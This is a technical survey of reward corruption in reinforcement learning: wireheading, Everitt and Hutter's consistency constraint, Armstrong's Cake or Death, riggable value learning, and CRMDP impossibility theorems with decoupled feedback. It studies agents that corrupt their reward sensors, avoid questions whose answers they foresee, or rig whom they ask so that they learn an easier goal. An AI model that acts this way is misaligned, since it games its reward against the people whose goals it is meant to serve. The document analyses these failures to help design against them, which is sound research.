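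The constraint can also rule out too many actions. It applies to every state that an action might lead to, however unlikely. If the robot knows that mopping has a one-in-a-million chance of splashing the sensor and producing a false reading, mopping is forbidden. In a realistic world almost every action carries some such risk, so the robot could be left with no permitted action. The theorem assumes that at least one exists. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether the condition could hold on average over states instead of in each one.

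They tested the theory on a toy model of 20 states, combining five inner states with four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could work properly, reverse the sign of the reward, always show −3 or always show 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, there were ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go directly to any state. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor showed 3. Under most parameter settings, the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states with a working sensor. States with a reversed sign were usually ruled out too, because the agent's beliefs were rarely symmetrical. The experiment confirms that the algebra works on a computer when B and C are available. Neither agent had to learn how its sensors behave, so the experiment is not evidence about whether a learning system could acquire suitable beliefs.

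### Does delusion have to be deliberate?

The theorem shows that the agent has no motive to corrupt its reward. The agent could still learn the wrong utility function, because it treats r as if it were ř. Everitt and Hutter rule this out by assuming that a state is free of delusion unless the agent deliberately chose a deluding action. The constrained agent has no reason to choose one, so its readings are sound and its updates are correct. They call this assumption very natural, because people who train reinforcement learners take for granted that the reward they send is the reward that arrives. They add that tampering with a sensor usually takes effort, which an agent without a motive would not make.

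The shower is a counterexample. Suppose, as before, that the house robot assigns a probability of 0.05 to the shower deserving a reward of 1, and that it does not know what water does to its sensor. It therefore also predicts a reading of 1 with probability 0.05. B and C agree, so stepping into the shower is consistency-preserving. If the robot steps in, perhaps to scrub the tiles, the sensor short-circuits and shows 1. The update rule then eliminates every candidate under which the shower deserves less, and C(1 | shower) rises from 0.05 to 1.

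On the second visit the robot knows from experience that the shower gives a reading of 1, so B(1 | shower) is also 1. The two beliefs agree again, the constraint permits the visit, and the shower now has the highest possible value. The theorem covers only one action, so this doesn't contradict it. But the constraint catches a corruption only if the agent can predict the false reading before it has learned from one. The calculation in the first section allowed for a fault with probability 0.2 and gave a posterior of 0.21 for the same reading. The 2016 rule doesn't allow for faults, so a single accidental reading gives a posterior of 1.

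Everitt and Hutter dropped the assumption within a year. In a 2017 paper with three co-authors, they introduced the shower example and proved that an agent using observed reward only as evidence can do as badly as one that maximises it.

### Where the belief about utility comes from

In the kitchen example, the constraint works because the robot gives the dirty kitchen a probability of 0.1. If that probability had been 1, the constraint would have allowed the robot to jam the sensor. Designers therefore have to supply a prior C(u) that agrees with B wherever the sensors work, and Everitt and Hutter say that how to do this robustly is an open question.

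Their most practical suggestion is to derive C from B. Designers may be unable to identify every delusion-free state, but they could find a few, for instance by running the agent under supervision. In each of these states, B(r | s) = Σᵤ C(u) · [u(s) = r] must hold for every reward r. Since B is known, this gives a system of linear equations in the unknown probabilities C(u). Each state supplies at most one equation per possible reward, so the number of states must be at least the number of candidate utility functions divided by the number of rewards. With ten candidates and seven rewards, the minimum is two, and two well-chosen states were enough in the experiment.

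From a mopped kitchen with a working sensor, the designers could learn that C should give mopping a probability of 0.8, but not the 0.1 for the dirty kitchen. To learn that, they would need another non-corrupt state, such as a dirty kitchen with a working sensor, and they would have to assume that jamming the sensor does not change the kitchen's value. The method can extend to corrupt states only if the candidate utility functions connect them to non-corrupt ones. In the experiment they did, because one short formula generated all ten candidates.

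There may also be no prior over the chosen candidates that fits B exactly. The designers could take the closest fit, but B and C would then differ slightly even where the sensors work, so a strict test would reject honest actions and a looser one would allow small delusions. Everitt and Hutter do not know how close the fit must be for their result to hold.

The list of candidates can also cause trouble if it includes the sensor-reading function from the previous section, which gives an agent reason to jam the sensor. This function fits every reading, deluded or not, so no reading can lower its probability, and each reading that eliminates a rival raises it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might have too little prior weight to matter, but they do not prove it.

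### Conservation of expected ethics

The first step of the no-wireheading proof is that a permitted action leaves the average belief about the goal unchanged. This step adapts a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). Armstrong studied agents that learn their values by asking people, and illustrated the danger with a thought experiment called "Cake or Death".

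Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its task is to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and its utility is the number of cakes or the number of deaths, depending on which task is correct. It can also ask its programmers first, and their answer will remove the uncertainty. If it cannot predict the answer, asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Without asking, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an expected utility of only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent asks.

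Now suppose it has worked out that the programmers will answer "cake". If it asks, it makes one cake, worth 1. If it does not ask, its values stay evenly split even though it knows what the answer would be, so three deaths are still worth 1.5. It therefore avoids the question and kills three people.

Armstrong compares this to a rule about ordinary beliefs. If a Bayesian knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of something, they should believe it today. More generally, the average of their possible future probabilities must equal their present one. He requires the same of beliefs about values, for every action a and every utility function u:

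expected future probability that u is correct, given a = present probability that u is correct

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. An agent that satisfies it and expects to hear "cake" already gives cake a probability of 1. It gains nothing by not asking, because it would bake the cake anyway.

The condition is not strong enough. Armstrong supposes that the agent can produce three of one item or one of the other, but does not yet know whether cake or death is the easy one. If it hears nothing about which item is right, it will find out which is easy and make three of those, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right item is the hard one, it can expect a utility of only 1, so it prefers not to listen. Yet the condition holds, because cake and death are equally likely to be right before and after the agent hears this.

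Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it must hold given any fact, including which item is easy. Everitt and Hutter's version is close to this, since it holds separately in every state that an action might lead to. Armstrong was not sure how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger condition, or whether it might be too strict to be useful. He turned instead to a design that compensates the agent for each change of values, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing one. However, this agent would give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain according to its present values.

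A year later, Armstrong (2016) gave a simpler counterexample to the original condition in an online post, *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*. An agent that learns from people's answers could build a robot that randomly rewires those people to give one answer or the other. If both answers were equally likely before and still are, the agent's average belief has not changed, but the answers no longer contain information about what people value. Ryan Carey pointed out in a comment that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already named much the same principle "Weak Desire Reflection" in 2008.

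### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

An agent can steer what it learns without tampering with its sensors. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils. It asks its supervisor which to make, phrasing the question so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". A better learner would disregard the answer, because the supervisor would almost certainly have given it whichever they wanted.

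Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cases in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They define a learning process as a rule that takes a complete history h of actions and observations and gives a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R. They distinguish two properties that a good process should have.

A process is unriggable if no policy can change the reward function that the agent expects to learn. Formally, the average

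Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards. If some policy can shift the average, the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment. For each possible environment μ there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ), such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can help it learn which environment it is in, but they cannot change which reward function belongs to that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

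The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Being a banker brings a reward of 10, and being a doctor brings 1. The learning rule is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
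| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their answer is a fact about the world that either parent can reveal. If they answer independently, each is equally likely to name either career, but whenever they disagree, the child's career depends on which parent it asks, so a child that knows both answers can choose its career by choosing whom to ask.

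Armstrong and colleagues built this choice into a small grid and trained agents on it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Money lies one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south. The money gives a reward of 10 if banker is the right career, the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if doctor is, and each step subtracts 0.1. The agent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asks a parent.

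In one version, the agent knows that both parents would answer "doctor". It could fetch the stethoscope and earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But as in Cake or Death, it avoids asking because it can foresee the answer. It learns to go straight to the money, which is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own uncertain standard but −0.1 by the standard both parents would have given it.

In another version, the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walks to the mother, hears the answer it already knew she would give, and returns to the money, for a total of 9.5. Going directly to the money would have earned 9.9 if banker was right, and would have taken fewer steps if doctor was right. The detour is worse under both reward functions, and the agent makes it only so that the learning process settles on the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable learning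 process, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent's best policy certain to do worse than another policy under all of them.

The two properties also classify the sensor faults described earlier. Jamming the sensor at 1 rigs the robot's learning, because it moves the probability that a dirty kitchen is right from 0.1 to 1. Crossing the wires when the odds are even leaves the average belief unchanged, so the process is unriggable but influenceable. The robot gains nothing from crossed wires in the one-action model, but in other settings an agent can sometimes gain from such influence. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays and make it want that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to want the other colour to win instead, without changing which colour it will play. The odds are even either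 way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues show that counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In one example, an agent must maximise the reward function that someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour, so it can write the note itself. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, its own note is not evidence of what that would have been. In the grid, they define the right career as the one the mother would have named if the agent had gone directly to her. The counterfactual agent need not visit her when it already knows her answer, so it earns 9.9 instead of 9.5.

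Some of the measured advantage comes from this choice of standard. When the parents answer independently, the ordinary agent asks the father, who is closer, and expects 5.2. Armstrong and colleagues score it by the mother's answer, which gives it only 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. If they had used the father's answer as the standard, the ordinary agent would have been right to follow it. The case where both parents would answer "doctor" avoids this problem because the ordinary agent fails by either parent's standard.

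Armstrong and colleagues also write that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. Among other things, they must define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply, just as Hibbard had to match "John Smith" to an agent's model. They must also be able to identify preferences that the agent has not affected. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) does not assume that a person's reward function is fixed, and models people whose preferences change and whom an AI system can influence. It compares eight definitions of alignment for this setting and finds that each one either may permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

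## The corrupt reward MDP and its impossibility results, 2017

The corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP, drops the 2016 assumption that only deliberate tampering corrupts a reward. In a CRMDP, any state can return a false reward for any reason. Everitt and Hutter introduced it with Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, and they used it to prove two impossibility results, one for a world where every pattern of corruption is possible and one for a far more convenient world with only two corrupt states.

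### The definition

A CRMDP is a list of six items:

μ = ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩

S and A are finite sets of states and actions, and R is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. T(s′ | s, a) is the transition function, and Ṙ(s) is the true reward of state s. These five items make up an ordinary MDP. The corruption function C takes a state and a true reward and returns the reward that the agent observes there. With the state written as a subscript, the observed reward function is

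R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

Suppose the house robot has two states, the kitchen and the shower. The true reward in the kitchen is 0.9, and the sensor works there, so C leaves every reward unchanged and the robot observes 0.9. The true reward in the shower is 0, but C turns every reward there into 1, so the robot observes 1.

Everitt and colleagues note that they could have listed the observed reward function R̂ in place of the corruption function C. C contains more detail than any agent could observe, because it gives a reading for every true reward the shower might have had, and the shower has only one. A sensor stuck at 1 and a sensor that swaps 0 and 1 are different corruption functions, but if the shower's true reward is 0, both read 1 on every visit.

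The model represents a hijacked reward channel as a set of states in which the observed reward is far from the true reward. It doesn't cover everything a delusion box can do, because the agent in a CRMDP always observes its state correctly and the corruption function never changes. For example, it doesn't describe a robot that feeds itself pictures of a spotless kitchen, because that robot has lost track of its state. Everitt and colleagues' open questions include hidden states, false information about the state, and corruption functions that the agent's actions can change.

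The agent doesn't know T, Ṙ or C. It knows only that its world belongs to a class M, which contains every combination of a transition function, a true reward function and a corruption function from three given sets. The agent knows less when these sets are larger. Formally, an agent is a policy that chooses each action based on the history of states, actions and observed rewards. That history doesn't include the true rewards, although they determine how well the agent does.

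### Regret

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, the true reward that an agent loses because it does not know which world it is in. Let Ġ(μ, π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect over t steps in world μ. Then

Reg(μ, π) = max over π′ of Ġ(μ, π′) − Ġ(μ, π)

The comparison policy π′ is the best one for μ, as if someone had told the agent everything about that world. For a whole class, worst-case regret is the regret in the member where the policy does worst:

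Reg(M, π) = max over μ in M of Reg(μ, π)

If the robot stands in the shower for 100 steps, it earns a true reward of 0. It would have earned 90 in the kitchen, so its regret is 90, or 0.9 per step. But its reward readings would total 100 in the shower and 90 in the kitchen, so judged by those readings, the robot would appear to have done as well as possible.

### Mirror worlds

The first result is the CRMDP No Free Lunch theorem. If the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function, then for every policy π

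Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ · max over π̌ of Reg(M, π̌)

The right-hand side is half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy. No amount of intelligence or experience can bring an agent's worst-case regret below this bound.

The proof pairs each world μ with a mirror image μ⁻, in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption function cancels the reversal:

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x)

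The observed reward is then the same in both worlds, because

C⁻ₛ(Ṙ⁻(s)) = Cₛ(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The theorem assumes evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1, so 1 − r is a possible reward whenever r is. Since the class contains all functions, it also contains the mirror world, where each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r.

An agent that gets the same observations behaves in the same way, so π visits each state equally often in both worlds. At every step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. Over t steps this gives

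Ġ(μ⁻, π) = t − Ġ(μ, π)

Let B be the highest total true reward that any policy can get in μ, and W the lowest. The policy that gets W in μ gets t − W in the mirror world, and no other policy does better there. The regret of π is therefore

- in μ: B − Ġ(μ, π)
- in μ⁻: (t − W) − (t − Ġ(μ, π)) = Ġ(μ, π) − W

These two regrets add up to B − W for every policy π, so the larger is at least (B − W)/2. The most regret that any policy can have in μ is also B − W. Taking μ to be the world where B − W is largest completes the proof.

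An example with two states illustrates the result. Suppose the kitchen and the shower both always give a reading of 1. In the first world, the kitchen's true reward is 1 and its sensor works, while the shower's true reward is 0 and its sensor is stuck at 1. In the second world, the true rewards are swapped, so the kitchen's sensor reverses every reward and the shower's stuck sensor happens to be right. The table gives the robot's regret over 100 steps for different ways of dividing its time between the two rooms.

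| Steps in the kitchen | Regret if the kitchen deserves 1 | Regret if the shower deserves 1 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The robot cannot get the last column below 50. A longer run does not help, because a million readings of 1 give the robot no more information about which room is right than the first two did.

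Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turns the proof into a game with two buttons, one of which gives a point each round. A scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports flip, so the button that used to give a point now seems to give nothing. Either the point has moved to the other button or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result, and both explanations fit every later report equally well.

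### The worst case and the average

Everitt and colleagues write in summary that without assumptions about the corruption "no agent can outperform a random agent". This is looser than their theorem, which allows worst-case regret to differ between policies by a factor of two. In the table, worst-case regret is 100 for a robot that never leaves the kitchen and 50 for one that divides its time equally.

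Acting at random doesn't always achieve the lower figure. Suppose the robot starts in a hallway with ten doors that lock behind it, and it knows which nine lead to the shower and which one leads to the kitchen. If it picks a door at random, it ends up in the shower nine times out of ten, so its regret is about 0.9 per step in the world where only the kitchen deserves a reward. If it tosses a fair coin to decide between the kitchen and the shower, its regret is about 0.5 per step in either world.

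The summary does hold for averages. Any policy's true rewards in a world and its mirror add up to t, so an agent that considers the two worlds equally likely expects a true reward of t/2 whatever it does. Older No Free Lunch theorems have this form. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if every way of labelling a set of examples "yes" or "no" is equally likely, every learning method is right on average about half the time on examples it has not seen.

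With corrupt rewards, the agent doesn't know the true reward even in states it has already visited. This makes the theorem hard to classify. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "reward corruption unsolvability" among the proven limits of induction, where experience so far fits too many hypotheses. The theorem seems to fit better in the paper's separate category of indistinguishability, which covers cases where no amount of data could identify the right hypothesis.

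### Limited corruption and easy environments

Everitt and colleagues find the theorem unsurprising, because a class that includes every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They then restrict the class. Their first assumption, limited reward corruption, divides the states into safe ones, none of which are corrupt, and risky ones, at most q of which are corrupt. The agent knows q but not which risky states are corrupt. The safe states might be those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, where engineers have checked every sensor.

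"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" rejected the more obvious assumption that the observed reward is always within some small amount ε of the true reward. That assumption would have made the problem easy, because any policy's readings would be within ε per step of its true reward. The policy with the highest readings could then fall short of the best policy by at most 2ε per step. With ε = 0.05, a robot that maximised its readings would lose no more than 0.1 per step. But the robot's reading in the shower is wrong by 1, the whole length of the scale, and the error is large in all of the paper's other examples too.

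Another line of research assumes a limit on the total corruption over the agent's lifetime. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives an algorithm whose regret over T episodes grows at most like √T plus the total corruption, ignoring constants and logarithms. If T is 10,000 and the total corruption is 50, this comes to about 150, or 0.015 per episode. The guarantee is useful against an attacker who can add only a limited amount of corruption. If a short circuit recurs in every episode, the total corruption grows as fast as T, and the bound no longer shows that regret per episode shrinks over time.

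The second assumption of Everitt and colleagues, an easy environment, removes obstacles that have nothing to do with corruption. It has three parts:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so it never falls into a trap.
- In every state, some action keeps the agent where it is.
- For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ.

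The third part requires at least half of the risky states to have a true reward of 1/2 or more. If there are n risky states, none can have a true reward below 1/n, because even one such state would exceed the permitted fraction.

Without this third part, the agent could face a needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which one state has a high true reward and all others have a true reward of 0. Such problems are hard even when the reward readings are accurate. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) shows that expecting simple functions helps a searcher little on average, partly because a needle function is simple to describe, but finding the needle takes about as many trials as there are places to look. In a CRMDP the needle state can also be corrupt and give a reading of 0, so the agent could visit it without noticing.

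Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can rarely stay wherever it chooses, except in toy problems and bandits (problems with one repeated choice). They assume it can partly because this strengthens a negative result, since the layout of the world can't explain why an agent fails if it can go anywhere and stay there.

### The RL agent and the CR agent

They then consider two idealised Bayesian agents. Each starts with a prior b that gives every world in the class a positive probability, and each has unlimited computing power. They differ only in what they maximise:

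- The RL agent maximises Σ_μ b(μ) · Ĝ(μ, π), its expected total of observed reward.
- The CR agent maximises Σ_μ b(μ) · Ġ(μ, π), its expected total of true reward.

Over a long run, the RL agent and the CR agent both usually explore first and then use what they have learned. If they learn that the shower's reading is false, the RL agent still goes to the shower, while the CR agent stays away. Practical methods approximate both agents. Tabular Q-learning converges to the RL agent's behaviour in simple settings. Everitt and colleagues suggest viewing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent infers a person's goal from that person's actions, as an attempt to build a CR agent.

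The CR agent also improves on the value reinforcement learning agent of 2016, which treated every reward reading as accurate. Its prior covers corruption functions as well as reward functions, and it allows for faulty readings when it updates. It should therefore be able to deal with corrupt rewards by reasoning about them, if any agent can.

### Six rooms

The second theorem shows that reasoning is not enough. For any number n ≥ 2 of risky states and any q from 2 to n, there is a class of CRMDPs that satisfies both assumptions and in which both agents have a worst-case average regret of

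1 − 1/n

in the long run. Since true rewards in such a world lie between 1/n and 1, no policy could do worse. The conference version of the paper has the total number of states in place of n, which gives the same figure only when there are no safe states.

Take a house of six rooms, all risky, with at most two corrupt. The robot can go from any room to any other in one step, or stay. It visits all six and gets these readings:

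| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward in world H | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward in world K | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

Every reading is right in world H, but in world K the readings in rooms 1 and 6 are false, which uses up the two corrupt states. The true rewards in world K are the same six numbers in a different order, so the environment is still easy. The RL agent settles in room 6 because its reading is the highest. If the CR agent assumes the readings are mostly right, it settles there too. In world K, both then earn 1/6 per step when room 1 would have given 1, so each has an average regret of 5/6, or about 0.83.

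A more suspicious CR agent might distrust a perfect score and choose room 5. But the class also contains a world in which the readings in rooms 5 and 1 are false, and the true rewards are 1/6 in room 5 and 1 in room 1. The same construction works against an agent that prefers room 2, 3 or 4. An agent that prefers the lowest reading settles in room 1 and loses 5/6 per step in world H, where nothing is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues explain that the CR agent typically ends up preferring one value of the observed reward, and that in some world in the class a bad state has that observed reward.

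Adding rooms increases the worst-case regret. In a house of 1,000 rooms with the same limit of two false readings, it rises to 0.999, even though 99.8 percent of the readings are right.

For the RL agent, the proof requires only that exactly one state has a reading of 1. For the CR agent, the prior b must be such that, in some world, the agent after visiting every state expects strictly more true reward from one state than from any other. Otherwise, the agent may be indifferent between states and could divide its time or choose at random, so the proof no longer shows where it will end up.

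Almost every prior meets this condition. In the earlier example of the kitchen and the shower, the robot is indifferent only if it gives the two mirror worlds exactly equal probability. At 0.51 against 0.49, it prefers one place, goes there and stays permanently. Everitt and colleagues state that the exceptions have measure zero for any nontrivial class, meaning that a prior picked at random would be an exception with probability 0. They add that some highly uniform priors may be exceptions.

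### What honest motives cannot supply

The CR agent has no incentive to deceive itself. It treats the reading as evidence, as Everitt and Hutter recommended in 2016, and would leave room 6 at once if it knew the reading there was false. But worlds H and K produce the same readings, so its relative confidence in them stays at the level set by its prior. The agent's goal determines how it uses information about corruption, but it receives none in this setting.

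The RL agent and the CR agent therefore have the same worst-case regret, but they fail for different reasons. Suppose an engineer tests the sensor in room 6 and tells both agents that it is broken. The CR agent leaves, but the RL agent stays because the room still gives the highest reading. If the engineer repairs the sensor instead, both agents leave.

In the ordinary CRMDP, nobody can give such a report, because the agent learns about the reward of a state only by being in it. Everitt and colleagues call these states self-observing. They also study decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about a state from elsewhere too. Nik Khah adds one verified record to his game, which gives the real result of one round next to the scorekeeper's report of it. Under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so this one comparison is enough to show which explanation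 is right.

A language model can have the record and still use it badly. Nik Khah tested three large language models on the game, requiring them to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. With the record in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B identified the lying scorekeeper every time. But when the scorekeeper was honest and nothing had changed, it called the scorekeeper a liar in 38 percent of cases. It made no such mistakes when the prompt stated the answer outright, so it could understand the question. It also did much worse when the check in the record was of round 6 instead of round 5, although the choice of round carries no information about honesty. These were immediate answers from models released in 2024, and a model that can reason at length may do better. The CR agent would not make these errors, because it is a perfect Bayesian by definition.

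### Whether worst cases matter

Many researchers distrust No Free Lunch theorems because the worlds that make learning impossible are mostly unlike the real one. Goldblum and colleagues show that real datasets are highly compressible, whereas nearly all the datasets the classic theorems average over are patternless noise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which Hutter himself co-wrote, calls the assumption that any observation is equally possible at any point "misguided". The same objection applies to a class of environments in which the kitchen's sensor may reverse every reward for no reason. Brcic and Yampolskiy note more generally that some impossibility theorems rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application.

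Everitt and colleagues do not claim that real sensors behave like this. They take the first theorem as a reason to "make precise in which way the observed reward is related to the true reward". In the six-room example, without such information, a robot that settles in any one room may lose 5/6 per step. Suppose the designers know that rooms 1 to 4 are dry and that only the wet rooms, 5 and 6, can give false readings. The true reward in room 4 is then certainly 4/6, so a robot that stays there can lose at most 1/3 per step. The readings are the same as before, and the improvement comes entirely from the designers' knowledge of which rooms can give false ones.

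A general preference for simple explanations can only partly replace such knowledge when rewards are corrupt, although *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that it can do so in classification, at least in principle. A mirror world in which every sensor reverses its input takes longer to describe than one in which every sensor works, so an agent that prefers simplicity will rightly give it less weight. The shower case is harder. If the robot has learned that clean rooms deserve 1 and everything else deserves 0, a reading of 1 in the shower is an exception. The exception may belong to the true reward function (the owner likes robots in the shower) or to the corruption function (the sensor is wet), and its description is about equally long either way.

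*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true reward changes only gradually between neighbouring states, so a sudden jump is a sign of corruption. This assumption makes some CRMDPs solvable, but it can turn out to be false, as can the assumption that at most q states are corrupt.

The charge of permissiveness applies less to the second theorem, since it allows only two corrupt states. A different objection is that worst-case regret ignores probability, so the theorem shows that the CR agent can fail badly but not how often it will. Suppose the agent gives world K a probability of 0.01 and world H a probability of 0.99. By moving into room 6, it expects to lose 0.01 × 5/6, or less than 0.01 per step, compared with an agent that knows the truth. If its prior is good, this is the right decision, and the regret of 5/6 occurs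 in one world out of a hundred.

The answer depends on how corrupt states come about. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers. This would rarely happen if two false readings fell at random among 1,000 rooms, but it is to be expected when an agent maximises readings, since a false reading of 1 makes a room its favourite. A CR agent is partly protected if its prior makes it suspect such readings, and otherwise it prefers the same room. This is a reason to take the worst case seriously, and it led Everitt and colleagues to consider quantilising agents, which pick at random among states with high readings.

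A related impossibility result holds without assuming arbitrary corruption functions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about unhackable proxies, which never rank two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies as the true reward does and trivial ones that rank them all equal. If it can choose only from a finite list, other unhackable proxies exist, except in some special cases. The theorem for continuous ranges applies to any environment, so it does not depend on strange sensors. But for any other proxy, it guarantees only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Those two policies may differ very little in true reward, and the agent may never have reason to choose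 between them, whereas regret in a CRMDP measures how much true reward the agent loses.

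## Checking rewards from elsewhere: decoupled feedback and sensory corruption

In the six-room house, the robot learned about a room's reward only while it was in that room. Everitt and colleagues see this as a basic weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent has no other report to check a corrupt state's inflated reading against. They therefore studied agents that can also learn about a state's reward while in other states. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

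### Decoupled feedback

The formal change is small. In place of a single observed reward function, there is now one for each state the agent may be in. R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward that the agent observes for state s′ while it is in state s. At each step, the agent receives a pair

⟨s′, R̂ₛ(s′)⟩

where s′ is a randomly chosen state. If s gives no information about s′, the second entry is blank, written #. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. An ordinary CRMDP is the special case in which every entry is blank unless s′ = s.

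An observation graph has an arrow from state s to state s′ whenever the agent can observe the reward of s′ from s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only arrow points back to itself. With decoupled feedback, arrows from the kitchen, the hallway and the bedroom may all point to the shower.

Decoupled feedback helps against sensory corruption because the sensor fails only in some places. A sensor that gets wet in the shower may give false readings there about every room in the house, but it works again in the dry hallway. The error depends on s, the agent's current state, and not on s′, the state whose reward the agent observes. An ordinary CRMDP cannot represent this difference because s and s′ are always the same state.

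The assumption of limited corruption is now that safe states give only correct reports or blanks, whichever state the report is about, and that at most q of the risky states give any false reports. Some such assumption is still necessary, because if every pattern of corruption is possible, the agent cannot tell a world without corruption from one in which all states give the same false reports.

### A worked example with two rooms

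The smallest example in the paper has two states, which we can call the hallway and the kitchen. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of the states is corrupt.

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a reward of 0 in the hallway and 1 in the kitchen. An agent with decoupled feedback gets reports about both rooms whichever room it is in, and both sets of reports give a reward of 0 for the hallway and 1 for the kitchen. The table lists the four possible pairs of true rewards and, for each pair, the rooms that would have to be corrupt to explain the reports.

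| True reward (hallway, kitchen) | Corrupt rooms needed, ordinary feedback | Corrupt rooms needed, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Kitchen | Both |
| 0, 1 | None | None |
| 1, 0 | Both | Both |
| 1, 1 | Hallway | Both |

Since at most one room is corrupt, the ordinary learner can rule out only the third row, so it can't determine the true reward of either room. With decoupled feedback, the agent can rule out every row except the second, because the others would require two corrupt rooms. It can therefore determine both true rewards.

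The agent was a little lucky that the reports from the two rooms agreed. Suppose the report from the hallway had put the kitchen's reward at 1 and the report from the kitchen had put it at 0. One of the rooms would then be corrupt, but the agent could not tell which. To be sure of always getting an answer, the agent needs reports from a third place.

### The majority-vote theorem

The general result covers any finite set of states in which the agent can get from every state to every other in a finite expected time. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward of every state s′ if at least one of two conditions holds for each s′:

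- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state, or
- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

In the first case, the report from the safe state is correct by assumption. In the second, suppose that n states give reports on s′, with n > 2q. At most q of these reports are false, so at least n − q are correct, which is more than q. All correct reports give the true reward, so the majority is right even if all the corrupt states give the same false report.

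In the six-room house, q was 2, so five observers would be enough for each room. Suppose the robot can now observe every room from every other. In world H, where no reading is false, the readings from all six rooms give room 6 a reward of 1. In world K, where rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt, the readings from the other four rooms give it a reward of only 1/6. At least four of the six readings in K therefore differ from those in H, so the robot can distinguish two worlds that looked the same to it before.

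The agent also has to collect the reports. Let D be the diameter of the environment, the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart when the agent takes the best route. By Markov's inequality, an agent on the best route reaches its destination within 2D steps at least half the time. An agent that acts at random happens to copy 2D correct actions with a probability of 1/|A|^(2D), where |A| is the number of actions. It therefore reaches any given state within an expected 4D|A|^(2D) steps. With |S| states, each visit has a 1/|S| chance of producing the report it needs, and there are |S|² combinations of place and report to collect. The total is at most

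4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

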